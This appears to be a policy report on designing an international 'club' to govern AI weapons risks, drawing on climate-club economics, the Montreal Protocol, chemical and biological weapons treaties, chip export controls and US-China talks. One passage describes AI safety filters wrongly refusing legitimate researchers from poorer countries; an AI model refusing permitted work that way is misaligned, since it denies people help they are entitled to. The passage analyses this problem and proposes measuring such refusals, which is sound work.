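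Each member of his club makes its polluters pay at least an agreed price per tonne, through a tax, permits or a mixture. Members also charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff covers shoes as well as steel, because its purpose is to make countries join. A tariff on the carbon in traded goods would miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so foreign tariffs on electricity would hardly affect its coal plants.

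The only way members of Barrett's treaty could punish a country for leaving was to cut their own emissions less. A club can instead take away something unrelated to the climate. Its members also have a reason to carry out a threat of small tariffs, which tend to benefit the countries that charge them because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep customers.

Nordhaus works through the American decision. Suppose that the other rich countries have joined, the agreed price is $25 and the tariff is 4%.

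| Effect on the United States, in billions of dollars a year | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect of the tariffs | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Without tariffs, the United States would lose $1.2 billion by joining and gain $7 billion by staying out. With tariffs, it would be $44.1 billion better off joining than staying out. Most of that difference is the $36.7 billion it would gain by charging tariffs on countries still outside, which would disappear once everyone had joined. Even without that gain, the United States would lose less by joining ($1.2 billion) than by staying out ($8.6 billion).

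Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and tested four carbon prices with tariffs from 0% to 10%. For each combination, he used a computer to search for a set of members that no region or group of regions could gain by joining or leaving.

| Agreed price per tonne | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | All 15 |
| $50 | 2% | No stable club; about 3 on average |
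| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | No stable club; about 4 on average |
| $100 | 10% | Not all 15 |

The club fails at high carbon prices because the cost of membership rises much faster than the cost of staying out. In Nordhaus's formula, quadrupling the carbon price multiplies the cost of cutting emissions by sixteen, while the harm from a given tariff stays the same. Similarly, a modest tariff might persuade governments to require AI safety tests, which cost a developer little compared with training a leading model. It would be much less likely to persuade them to stop their companies from training such models at all.

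AI also has no single number to negotiate over, like the carbon price. Nordhaus thinks a single number makes negotiation easier, but an AI club would have to agree on tests, safeguards and rules for releasing model weights. His climate model treats every tonne of emissions as equally harmful. He warns that a sudden catastrophic threshold could make a club less stable, and a few dangerous AI models could create such a threshold.

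### What if outsiders retaliate?

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with their own tariffs, and he wanted the treaty to forbid retaliation. Hagen and Schneider drop that assumption in *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*. They find that if outsiders retaliate, tariffs help only a club that is already large, and can otherwise make cooperation worse. Even a club that grows may lose a lot from the disruption to trade. Hagen and Schneider regard both Europe and the United States as indispensable members.

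Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025) also allows for retaliation but reaches a more hopeful result. They looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join.

| Founding members | Highest price per tonne | Cut in world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% |
| European Union and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| European Union, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

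A worldwide carbon price that reflected all the damage from emissions would cut them by 41%, and the largest founding group achieves about two-thirds of that cut. When Europe and the United States start the club, close trading partners such as Canada and Turkey join first, followed by China, and then Australia and India.

However, these penalties are typically equivalent to a tariff of about 17%, well above the 2–5% that Nordhaus found sufficient for most of his cases. The model also assumes that the founders will keep to the rules if they end up better off than they are today, so it is more useful for predicting which countries would follow than which would volunteer to start.

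Tariffs have also become common for other reasons. After the US Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs in February 2026, his administration imposed a temporary 10% global tariff, according to Mondaq's *Administration Announces New Section 301 Investigations Into Structural Excess Capacity And Production* (2026). The tariff applied regardless of how carefully a country managed AI risks, so it gave countries no reason to manage them better. A government that expects to face American tariffs whatever it does will see less value in joining a club to avoid them.

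Trade law is another obstacle, because members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised to treat each other equally and to keep their tariffs below agreed ceilings. Nordhaus thought it unwise to look for a loophole and proposed amending the law, which would need the consent of many countries that the tariffs might hit. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026) instead proposes a club meant to work under existing rules. An AI club could also appeal to the WTO exception for essential security interests, which might cover advanced chips but would be hard to apply to ordinary goods such as shoes.

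### What Europe's carbon charge has achieved

The European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism is the closest thing to a working version. Since January 2026 it has made importers pay for the carbon dioxide released in making iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of production. If making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the European carbon price is €80 a tonne, the importer owes €160. If the exporting country already charges its steelmakers €50 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, that country keeps €100 and Europe gets only €60.

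Europe's carbon charge on imports seems to have persuaded some governments to adopt a carbon price. *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026) compares 163 countries between 2014 and 2025. Countries that sold Europe more of the affected goods became more likely to adopt a carbon price after 2019, when the European Commission previewed the charge. Each extra percentage point of exposure to the charge raised the probability by about 2%. Some of these countries may also have followed Europe for political reasons, since its trading partners include neighbours that hope to join the Union.

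The response came mainly from richer countries. Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) suggests that poorer ones lacked the money and officials to set up a carbon price, and recommends giving them technical help. AI safety testing would probably show the same pattern, because few countries have experts who can run the tests.

In the model in *How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2026), Europe's carbon price alone cuts European emissions by 505 million tonnes a year. Global emissions fall by only 305 million tonnes, because some production moves abroad and cheaper fossil fuels encourage other countries to burn more. Adding a carbon charge on imports raises the global cut to 399 million tonnes, and to 691 million when Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan introduce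 carbon prices to avoid the charge. China would do so only if the required price were below $20 a tonne, a fifth of the European price in the model.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour see little benefit in border charges, which reduce world emissions by only a further 1.3% in their model. Part of the reason is that the model does not count foreign governments that change their laws to claim a deduction.

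Countries have also resisted the charge, as Nordhaus's critics expected. In September 2026 the WTO set up a panel to hear a complaint from Russia, and Business Standard's *India reserves third-party rights in Russia-EU CBAM trade dispute in WTO* (2026) lists the United States, China, India and Japan among the third parties following the case. Down To Earth's *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* explains Russia's claims that the charge treats goods differently by origin, exceeds Europe's tariff ceilings and creates illegal barriers through its paperwork. Developing countries object more broadly. At the 2025 climate summit, countries with more than half the world's population warned in a statement that such measures could become protectionism (IndiaSpend's *The Other Tariffs Parties Have To Address At COP30* reports the dispute).

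A powerful outsider can also bargain for special treatment. In 2025 the European Union promised the United States more flexibility on its carbon border tax, and India's own trade deal has a clause that could give it the same concessions, according to The Indian Express' *US begins probe into EU’s carbon border tax* (2026). The United States still wasn't satisfied, and in October 2026 its trade office asked businesses "whether and what enforcement action may be appropriate", according to Akin's *USTR Seeks Business Input On The EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2026). European officials would find it even harder to defend a charge tied to disputed tests of AI models than one tied to measured emissions.

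### Two treaties that limited trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries that had not joined from 1990, and stop selling CFCs to them from 1993. Each new member shrank the market open to non-members, so staying out became less attractive.

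China and India nevertheless stayed out at first. The treaty already gave poorer countries ten more years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund that would pay those countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

The trade limits probably deserve part of the credit. Barrett's review of environmental treaties, which Nordhaus cites, found that the few treaties that greatly changed countries' behaviour included outside penalties of this kind. But without the fund, the limits were not enough to bring in China and India. The United States had an unusually strong reason to act, because its government expected the health benefits to exceed the costs even if other countries did nothing. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes they could sell.

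The Montreal fund succeeded even though countries can always dispute how to divide a shared gain, a problem that led Nordhaus to leave payments out of his model. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can propose taking 110 each and leaving 80 for the third, and any new division can be challenged in the same way. The fund limited such disputes by paying only for agreed extra costs. An AI fund could similarly pay for a testing laboratory or for training inspectors, and countries would not have to negotiate over the wider benefits of AI.

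The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts members' trade with non-members in three groups of chemicals. Members may not supply non-members with the most dangerous group, which includes nerve agents. Since 2000 they have also been barred from trading with non-members in the second group, which includes weapons ingredients with some industrial uses. For the third group, which has large industrial uses, the non-member's government must certify how the buyer will use the chemicals.

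American chemical companies estimated that these limits could cost them up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out of the treaty. They lobbied for it even though it would bring inspectors into their own plants. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

The trade limits are a much less convincing explanation for most of the other 192 memberships. Few of those countries had chemical weapons, so joining required little of them. The limits have not brought in Egypt or Israel, which both have chemical industries but treat membership as a security question. Syria joined in 2013 because the United States was threatening air strikes, not because it needed ingredients. Trade limits therefore seem to work best on undecided governments whose companies want foreign customers. A government that considers leading AI vital to its defence may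 stay out, as Egypt and Israel have.

### Clubs designed for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country had adopted minimum safety rules for civilian AI and was enforcing them. Members would refuse to import goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries, and would stop selling those countries the chips and other inputs needed to build AI. Aviation already works a little like this. A UN agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries whose supervision it judges inadequate.

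Certifying countries would keep foreign inspectors out of most companies, which should make certification easier to accept. But a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer designed a pump using a model from an uncertified country. The members of the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem when they considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, and they decided that such a ban was not feasible. A ban on buying AI services directly from uncertified countries would be easier to enforce, though people could still download open-weight models for free.

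*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies only on chips. Under its proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of leading developers. Belfield chose chips partly because so few companies can make them. Many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of sensitive nuclear equipment.

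Belfield proposes verifying the agreement in stages. Each chip would first get a unique number in a registry. Inspectors would then check at random that chips were where their owners said, and manufacturers might eventually build security features into the chips. Domestic regulators could also receive reports on how large data centres use their chips. These measures could show that a company was training a large model, but not whether the model could explain how to make a virus. The scheme relies on tests before and after training to determine that.

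The scheme also assumes that dangerous models will keep needing enormous computing power. Belfield concedes that his case would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods. DeepSeek's low training costs suggest this is a serious problem, and small biological models make it worse for weapons risks in particular.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft and how the company makes decisions. A network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would appeal to governments mainly because their rivals would have to follow the same rules.

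The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range, and most suggest revising it as training becomes more efficient. The audits have limits too. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. A country could therefore lose its chips over a disputed audit result, or keep them while its companies built a dangerous model.

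### What about countries without leading AI firms?

Most countries have no company that could train a leading model, so a rule for such companies places almost no burden on them today. Their membership still matters, because a developer might move to one of them to escape the rules, and their governments control laboratories, ports and DNA sellers. Belfield's proposed international agency would therefore, like the IAEA, both promote access to AI and guard against its misuse.

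The benefit could take several forms, which differ in how easily the recipient could misuse them and the provider could withdraw them. Money for training officials is safe but may not be very attractive. Chips are attractive, but a government that receives them can keep them after breaking its promises, much as India kept the plutonium from its Canadian-supplied reactor. Access to computers in another country gives researchers much of the same benefit, and the host can end it in a day. Some governments might therefore refuse to depend on it for their hospitals or tax offices.

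A workable bargain might offer a country remote computing, some local chips and the kind of help the Montreal fund provided. In return, the country could agree to screen DNA orders, report large data centres and recognise other members' safety tests.

| Proposal | What members get | What they must do | How others would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Cheng's club | Tax credits and free trade in chips | Take care to reduce weapons risks | Left to an expert group |
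| Trager and colleagues | Access to members' markets and AI inputs | Adopt and enforce minimum standards | Audits of national regulation |
| Belfield's chip agreement | Permission to import advanced chips | Regulate leading developers | A chip registry and random audits |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Assurance that rivals face the same limits | Audit large models and pause if necessary | A network of safety institutes |
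| Benefit-sharing | Computing, technical help or money | Basic rules, such as DNA screening | Inspections and reports |

### How much is access to chips worth?

For many countries, the valuable part of an offer of free trade in chips would be freedom from export controls, because most large trading economies have already removed their tariffs on semiconductors under a 1996 WTO agreement.

A ban on chip exports also differs from Nordhaus's tariffs because the countries imposing it lose sales, whereas tariffs bring in revenue and may lead foreign sellers to charge less. If a club refused to sell $10 billion of chips to an outsider, companies inside the club would lose that income and would probably lobby to end the ban. Members would also be tempted to make the sales that others refused.

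In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a system that came close to a chip club. About 18 allies could buy chips freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and a few others remained largely shut out. The Trump administration cancelled the system that May, before companies had to comply, and made deals with individual governments instead. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. These terms did not require China to test its AI models for weapons risks, and selling access for money leaves the United States with less to offer in return for safety measures.

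The reward would still be valuable to most buyers, because China cannot yet replace American chips in large numbers. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. As long as Chinese companies need more chips than Huawei can make, Huawei will have few to spare for countries that a club shuts out.

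The alternatives are improving, though. In December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling a substantial share of live requests to one of its models, V4.1 Flash. This reduces the harm that a ban would do to a country that mainly wants to use AI. It doesn't prove that Huawei can replace Nvidia in training, which is harder than running a model for customers.

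Such a country may not need to train a model, because it can download a Chinese one. Even American companies with easy access to the best chips do this. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had adopted Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to customise. A club could therefore threaten to make an outsider's AI slower and more expensive, but not to cut off its access to AI entirely.

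Chips are therefore a stronger reward for governments that want their own leading AI companies, such as the Gulf states, than for governments content to use models made elsewhere. Offering chips does not stop a small group that needs only one computer and a downloaded model. The club could affect that group only indirectly, by persuading a government to make its developers remove dangerous abilities from their models before publishing them.

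### Would China be a member or the target?

China makes a large difference to the climate club that Farrokhi and Lashkaripour modelled, and it may matter even more to an AI club, because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. If the club required its members to keep dangerous models private but Chinese developers kept publishing theirs, attackers would use the Chinese models.

Several proposals would begin by uniting countries against China. Belfield builds his chip agreement on existing American export controls. He also suggests that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models together, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the final phase of that project. Starting with allies makes some sense, since they trust each other more and control most of the chip supply. But by the time they invited China, it might have spent years building its own chip supply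 and have less reason to accept.

China may already prefer independence to a reward that Washington can withdraw. In 2025, Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips, even though the United States allowed their sale. A promise of further imports would not persuade officials who want their companies to buy Chinese chips.

A fairer offer would set the same published conditions for every country and supply chips in stages as inspectors confirmed that a government was enforcing its rules. China could contribute its own testing standards, and Chinese and American laboratories could test models from each other's countries. Both governments would then have to reveal something about their most advanced systems, which their armed forces also want to use.

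The United States would have to give up more than sales revenue, because it restricts chips largely to slow China's military progress, and safety tests for chatbots would not remove that concern. If the United States intends to keep the controls however carefully China regulates its developers, they give China no reason to join, though they may still slow it down.

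## Who would run the scheme, and would the major powers join?

Governments that could lose their supply of chips will want to know who decides whether they have broken the rules, and companies will want to know who decides how much tax they owe. Pan and Cheng leave most of these decisions to an expert group.

### Four jobs that nobody does yet

| Job | Who could do it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
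| Scoring models | National AI institutes, with advice from the OPCW on chemistry | A shared test and access to every company's models |
| Collecting money | National tax offices | A rule for sending part of it abroad |
| Certifying security work | The agencies that use the tools, such as the IAEA | Staff, and independence from donors |
| Settling disputes | Courts for companies, arbitrators for governments | Judges whom both sides accept |

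Governments may disagree about scores, especially for their own companies. Suppose the tax is €1 million a point, and an American institute gives an American chatbot 25 while a European one gives it 35. Averaging the two scores would make the bill €30 million, but the American institute could cut it to €25 million by submitting 15 instead. Using the middle of three scores would make this kind of manipulation harder. If a third institute gave the chatbot 32, the bill would be €32 million whether the American institute submitted 25 or 15. But companies might refuse to show an unreleased model to a foreign government.

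Collecting the money is easier, because the IAEA and the OPCW already bill their members every year. Governments could pay larger bills out of the new tax, so no international body would have to tax companies directly.

The agencies that use donated tools know best whether they work. But if these agencies decided how much tax their donors saved, an agency short of money might be generous to keep its donor happy. The Global Partnership could instead publish a list of work that earns credit. Canada led an effort in 2025 to identify technologies that help or threaten weapons security, according to Wilton Park, and Stimson Center's *A Critical Juncture* (2025) describes the partnership's plan for a strategy on these technologies. Russia and China are not members, so they might reject the partnership's decisions.

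A company could challenge its score in a national court, although the court might need to see test questions that assessors want to keep secret. Governments would have more trouble settling disputes with each other. The World Trade Organization's appeals body lost the ability to hear new cases in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of judges. Some governments that lost a case have since stalled the ruling by filing an appeal that the body cannot hear. An AI agreement would probably need its own arbitrators.

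### What became of the proposed route

Pan and Cheng wanted governments to affirm that Resolution 1540 covers AI risks, partly through the Security Council committee that oversees it. That committee has had trouble agreeing on much simpler things, and in August 2025 it still had no work programme for the year. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, the American delegate accused Russia of keeping the committee's experts away from events, including ones on synthetic pathogens, and accused China of holding up the programme in a dispute over export controls. China rejected the accusation. Russia objected to bringing in topics such as digital development and information security, and would probably object to AI too.

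By March 2026 the committee had a plan for the coming year, but Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) notes that it had no chair and only six of its nine experts. Any committee member can block the experts' proposals by objecting, and Russia and the United States disagree about whether to loosen that control.

The next opportunity is a full review of the resolution, due by December 2027. South Korea has asked whether the form used to record what each state has done, last revised in 2017, still suits new technology. Adding a question about AI to the form would achieve a little of what Pan and Cheng want without reinterpreting the resolution, though Russia would still have to agree.

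They also hoped that the 2026 Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would urge states to report on their incentive schemes. The conference ended on 22 May without an outcome document, the third review conference in a row to do so. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on stating in the document that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

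AI was a minor topic even in the drafts. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft mentioned human control over nuclear weapons and measures to reduce the risks from new technologies. The last draft dropped both and kept only a reference to discussing the technologies' risks and benefits. The next review conference is in 2031, and several more generations of AI models will have been released and replaced by then.

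The General Assembly has apparently not created the group of governmental experts that Pan and Cheng proposed. Creating the group would be the easiest of their steps, because the Assembly can do it by majority vote, though the group would normally need consensus to adopt a report. The UN has a panel of 40 independent scientists and other experts on AI, which published its first findings in July 2026. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel could advise on how to evaluate models, but its members do not represent governments and cannot commit them to a tax.

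### Progress on chemical weapons, delay on biological ones

The OPCW has done more than the other weapons bodies to prepare for AI. Its advisers published a report in March 2026 with 16 recommendations, and governments were unusually cooperative in supporting the work. The OPCW says the European Union and the United States paid for it and China hosted one of the meetings, in Shanghai.

*Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026) reports that the advisers want a set of early warning signs, such as suspicious patterns of questions or unusual attempts to make a chemical. If governments and AI companies used the same list, an assessor could score a company by checking whether its filters detected those signs. The advisers also want the OPCW to depend less on outsiders for its AI work. Offsets fit poorly with that aim because they would encourage companies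 to donate tools that inspectors might then need the companies to maintain.

The advisers gave scientific advice and left political decisions, which would include any new powers over companies, to the OPCW's director-general and member states.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still negotiating the basic machinery that the OPCW already has. A working group has spent four years on proposals to strengthen the treaty. One is a system for reviewing new science, which could give members regular advice on AI. The group missed its December 2025 deadline and received three more weeks of meetings in 2026. By the end of the August session, 93.5% of the draft text was agreed or nearly agreed, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

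The remaining text includes some of the hardest questions, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out transfer controls. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep their right to refuse risky exports. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the group's five remaining days for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the conference that created the group, warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding" if the group fails.

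Some delegates have privately considered moving the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol contains no promise to share biology for peaceful purposes, so negotiators would have less to argue about, but poorer countries would also be less inclined to take part.

### The American promise of AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The promise surprised specialists, because the United States had rejected a verification protocol in 2001 and had resisted the idea ever since. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the promise "brilliant".

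Very little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* points out that the subject took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and that the White House published no plan. When the working group met in December, the United States held a lunchtime event instead of submitting a paper on the idea. At the event, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said AI could help governments with their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification again only at the end, without connecting it to AI.

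The idea also has a technical problem because a laboratory can use the same equipment to develop a medicine or a weapon, and some experts therefore doubt that anyone can truly verify the convention. Software might spot an undeclared laboratory or an odd purchase, but working out a laboratory's purpose would be as hard for software as for a human inspector.

Fluegel thinks governments should treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about its details. He suggests that the United States could give poorer countries American AI tools for medical research and for reporting under the convention. This would help it meet its promise of peaceful cooperation and create customers for its technology. The uranium sale lasted partly because it also served both sides' commercial interests. But the opening may not last. In August 2026, almost a year after the speech, the working group was still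 negotiating what future discussions of verification might cover.

### What do Washington and Beijing want?

The United States opposes global rules for AI but is willing to discuss particular dangers. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* reports that he was open to working with other countries on harms such as cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. Cooperation on biological or chemical weapons, which he did not mention, would fit the same approach, but a global tax would not.

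China speaks more warmly about international governance. After the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, its foreign ministry said the countries should work together on AI and confirmed plans for an official dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "protocol" meant in particular "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This is closer to the purpose of Pan and Cheng's scheme than anything else the two governments have discussed. The protocol would be difficult to carry out while Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models.

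In September the presidents met again in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, with a round of the dialogue to follow in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reports that Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that he did not want to open up American AI to China while it led by at least a year. Chinese experts are therefore unlikely to test unreleased American models soon.

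Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). After the presidents met on 19 November, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

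An agreement about military decisions does nothing to stop terrorists from misusing chatbots, but it may have been easier to reach than one about misuse. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, considers military AI the easiest subject for the two countries to make progress on, because both want to avoid an accidental war. It thinks distrust over the origins of COVID-19 makes misuse harder to discuss.

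The United States and China are both building parts of a testing system at home. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) notes that the Shanghai AI Lab's framework requires tests for extreme risks before release. In June Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary arrangement that would give the US government up to 30 days' access to a leading model before its release. The American arrangement rules out compulsory licences and concentrates on cybersecurity, so it would have to cover biological and chemical risks as well before it was much use for weapons risks.

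### Poorer countries and the "exclusive club"

Pan and Cheng propose rewarding an "exclusive club" of responsible innovators. Pakistan used a similar phrase critically in the Security Council debate of August 2025, warning that groups of countries that control exports should not be seen as "exclusive clubs" serving political and commercial interests. It wants a UN working group, open to every country, to protect access to technology and examine exporters' refusals to sell. China also called for an end to restrictions that keep developing countries from using technology peacefully.

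China has its own reasons to say so, since American export controls mainly target it, but many poorer countries share the concern. In the talks on sharing pathogens, Indonesia said on behalf of a group of countries that they did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*. The African Group insists that sharing viruses and sharing the resulting medicines must go together. Governments that take this view about vaccines will probably apply it to AI as well.

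Safeguards can also limit access unintentionally. When Anthropic judges whether a biologist's questions are dangerous, it considers the user's country and the credibility of their institution, according to NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*. These criteria are sensible, but they could make a model less useful to an honest scientist at a little-known university in a poor country than to one at Harvard. If a tax rewarded companies for stricter filters and ignored wrongful refusals, they would have little reason to fix this. An assessor could measure how often a model refuses legitimate researchers in different countries and count those refusals against the company.

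The OPCW's advisers recommend pairing countries that are advanced in AI with developing ones for training and technical help. This follows a 2024 conference in Morocco that stressed the need to make AI's benefits accessible to all regions (OPCW, 2025). Training is cheap and hard to misuse, but it does not give poorer countries a say in the rules. An AI fund could give them one by copying the Montreal Protocol's fund, whose executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from richer ones. However, the United States might be reluctant to join a body in which it had one vote among fourteen.

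### Is it too early for an agreement?

James Lewis of CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, calls demands for an international AI agreement premature. In his view, governments first have to see the same danger and agree that they need to deal with it together. The Cuban Missile Crisis led them to do so for nuclear weapons, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. He also thinks governments don't understand AI well enough to set limits that would last. A missile agreement can specify range and payload, but nobody has found equally lasting measures for an AI model. He would rather amend existing treaties. He doubts that AI removes the main obstacle to biological weapons, which is that they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker.

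Lewis wrote soon after American scientists first used AI to design viruses, when he saw little willingness in China or Russia to discuss the risks seriously. China has since agreed to a dialogue, which weakens that part of his argument. His point about limits has held up much better, because developers themselves struggle to say when a model has become too dangerous. But his alternative, amending the existing treaties, looks hardly easier than a new agreement, because it would need the consent of the same governments, which cannot agree on a committee chair or a paragraph about Iran.

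R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends that the United States talk with China but sign nothing. It cites the naval treaty that limited battleships after the First World War. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building freely, after its rivals had spent years designing their fleets around the limits. A treaty that capped AI training could leave a country similarly far behind if its rival cheated. Agreeing on safeguards for finished models is less risky, because a company could remove a filter within days if the other side broke its promise.

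The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, argued in September 2026 that Trump and Xi should start work on AI and biological weapons immediately. Anthropic had just reported its cases of misuse, but NTI worries most about what the two governments might believe about each other. Prominent Americans say that AI could become immensely powerful and that China must not come out ahead. Chinese leaders may conclude that the United States is preparing something hostile, perhaps including biological weapons, and respond with a programme of their own. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, because steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel threatened.

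This is a good reason for governments to talk before anyone knows how to measure the risk, since they can explain their biological research to each other without agreeing on a score. It is a much weaker reason for a tax. Lewis and NTI therefore disagree less than they seem to, because he mainly opposes a formal agreement and NTI mainly wants talks.

### Everyone, two powers or a small group?

A universal scheme would leave attackers fewer places to go and give poorer countries a voice from the start. But consensus becomes very difficult in a large group. If each of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 191 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be only about 15%. For the 15 members of the Security Council it would be 86%, and for two countries 98%. Real governments influence each other, and the United States and China are much harder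 to satisfy than two typical countries, so these figures only illustrate the effect of group size.

The United States and China could cover a great deal by themselves. The UN panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and that their companies make almost all the leading general-purpose models. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the two countries to begin with chemical and biological misuse and cyberattacks, without negotiating specific outcomes first. They cite a test in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Both countries would benefit if China fixed that, since an epidemic could easily reach China too.

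The two governments might start by agreeing on a few kinds of request that every model should refuse. Each could test its own companies' models and explain its methods to the other, without handing over the models or the most dangerous test questions. They could also use the new incident channel to warn each other about a suspected weapons plot. These steps would produce some of the common standards that a tax would need, without requiring a tax or an international inspector.

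Other countries might resent rules written by two rivals. GCSP describes a broader approach in which governments would agree on a short list of extreme risks, test the largest models before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours. The European Union, South Korea, Brazil and India are among those that already have laws or guidance that move in this direction. But the proposed threshold for the largest models, about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations in training, would exclude small biological models.

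A group that included neither the United States nor China could still charge companies that sell to its citizens. American AI companies might pay to keep European customers, for example, but their government would probably object. Helberg has already warned Europe that its existing rules are driving American companies away. The group would have no control over how Chinese or American developers release their model weights. It could fund defence more freely, because France or Japan can pay for better DNA screening in another country without American or Chinese approval.
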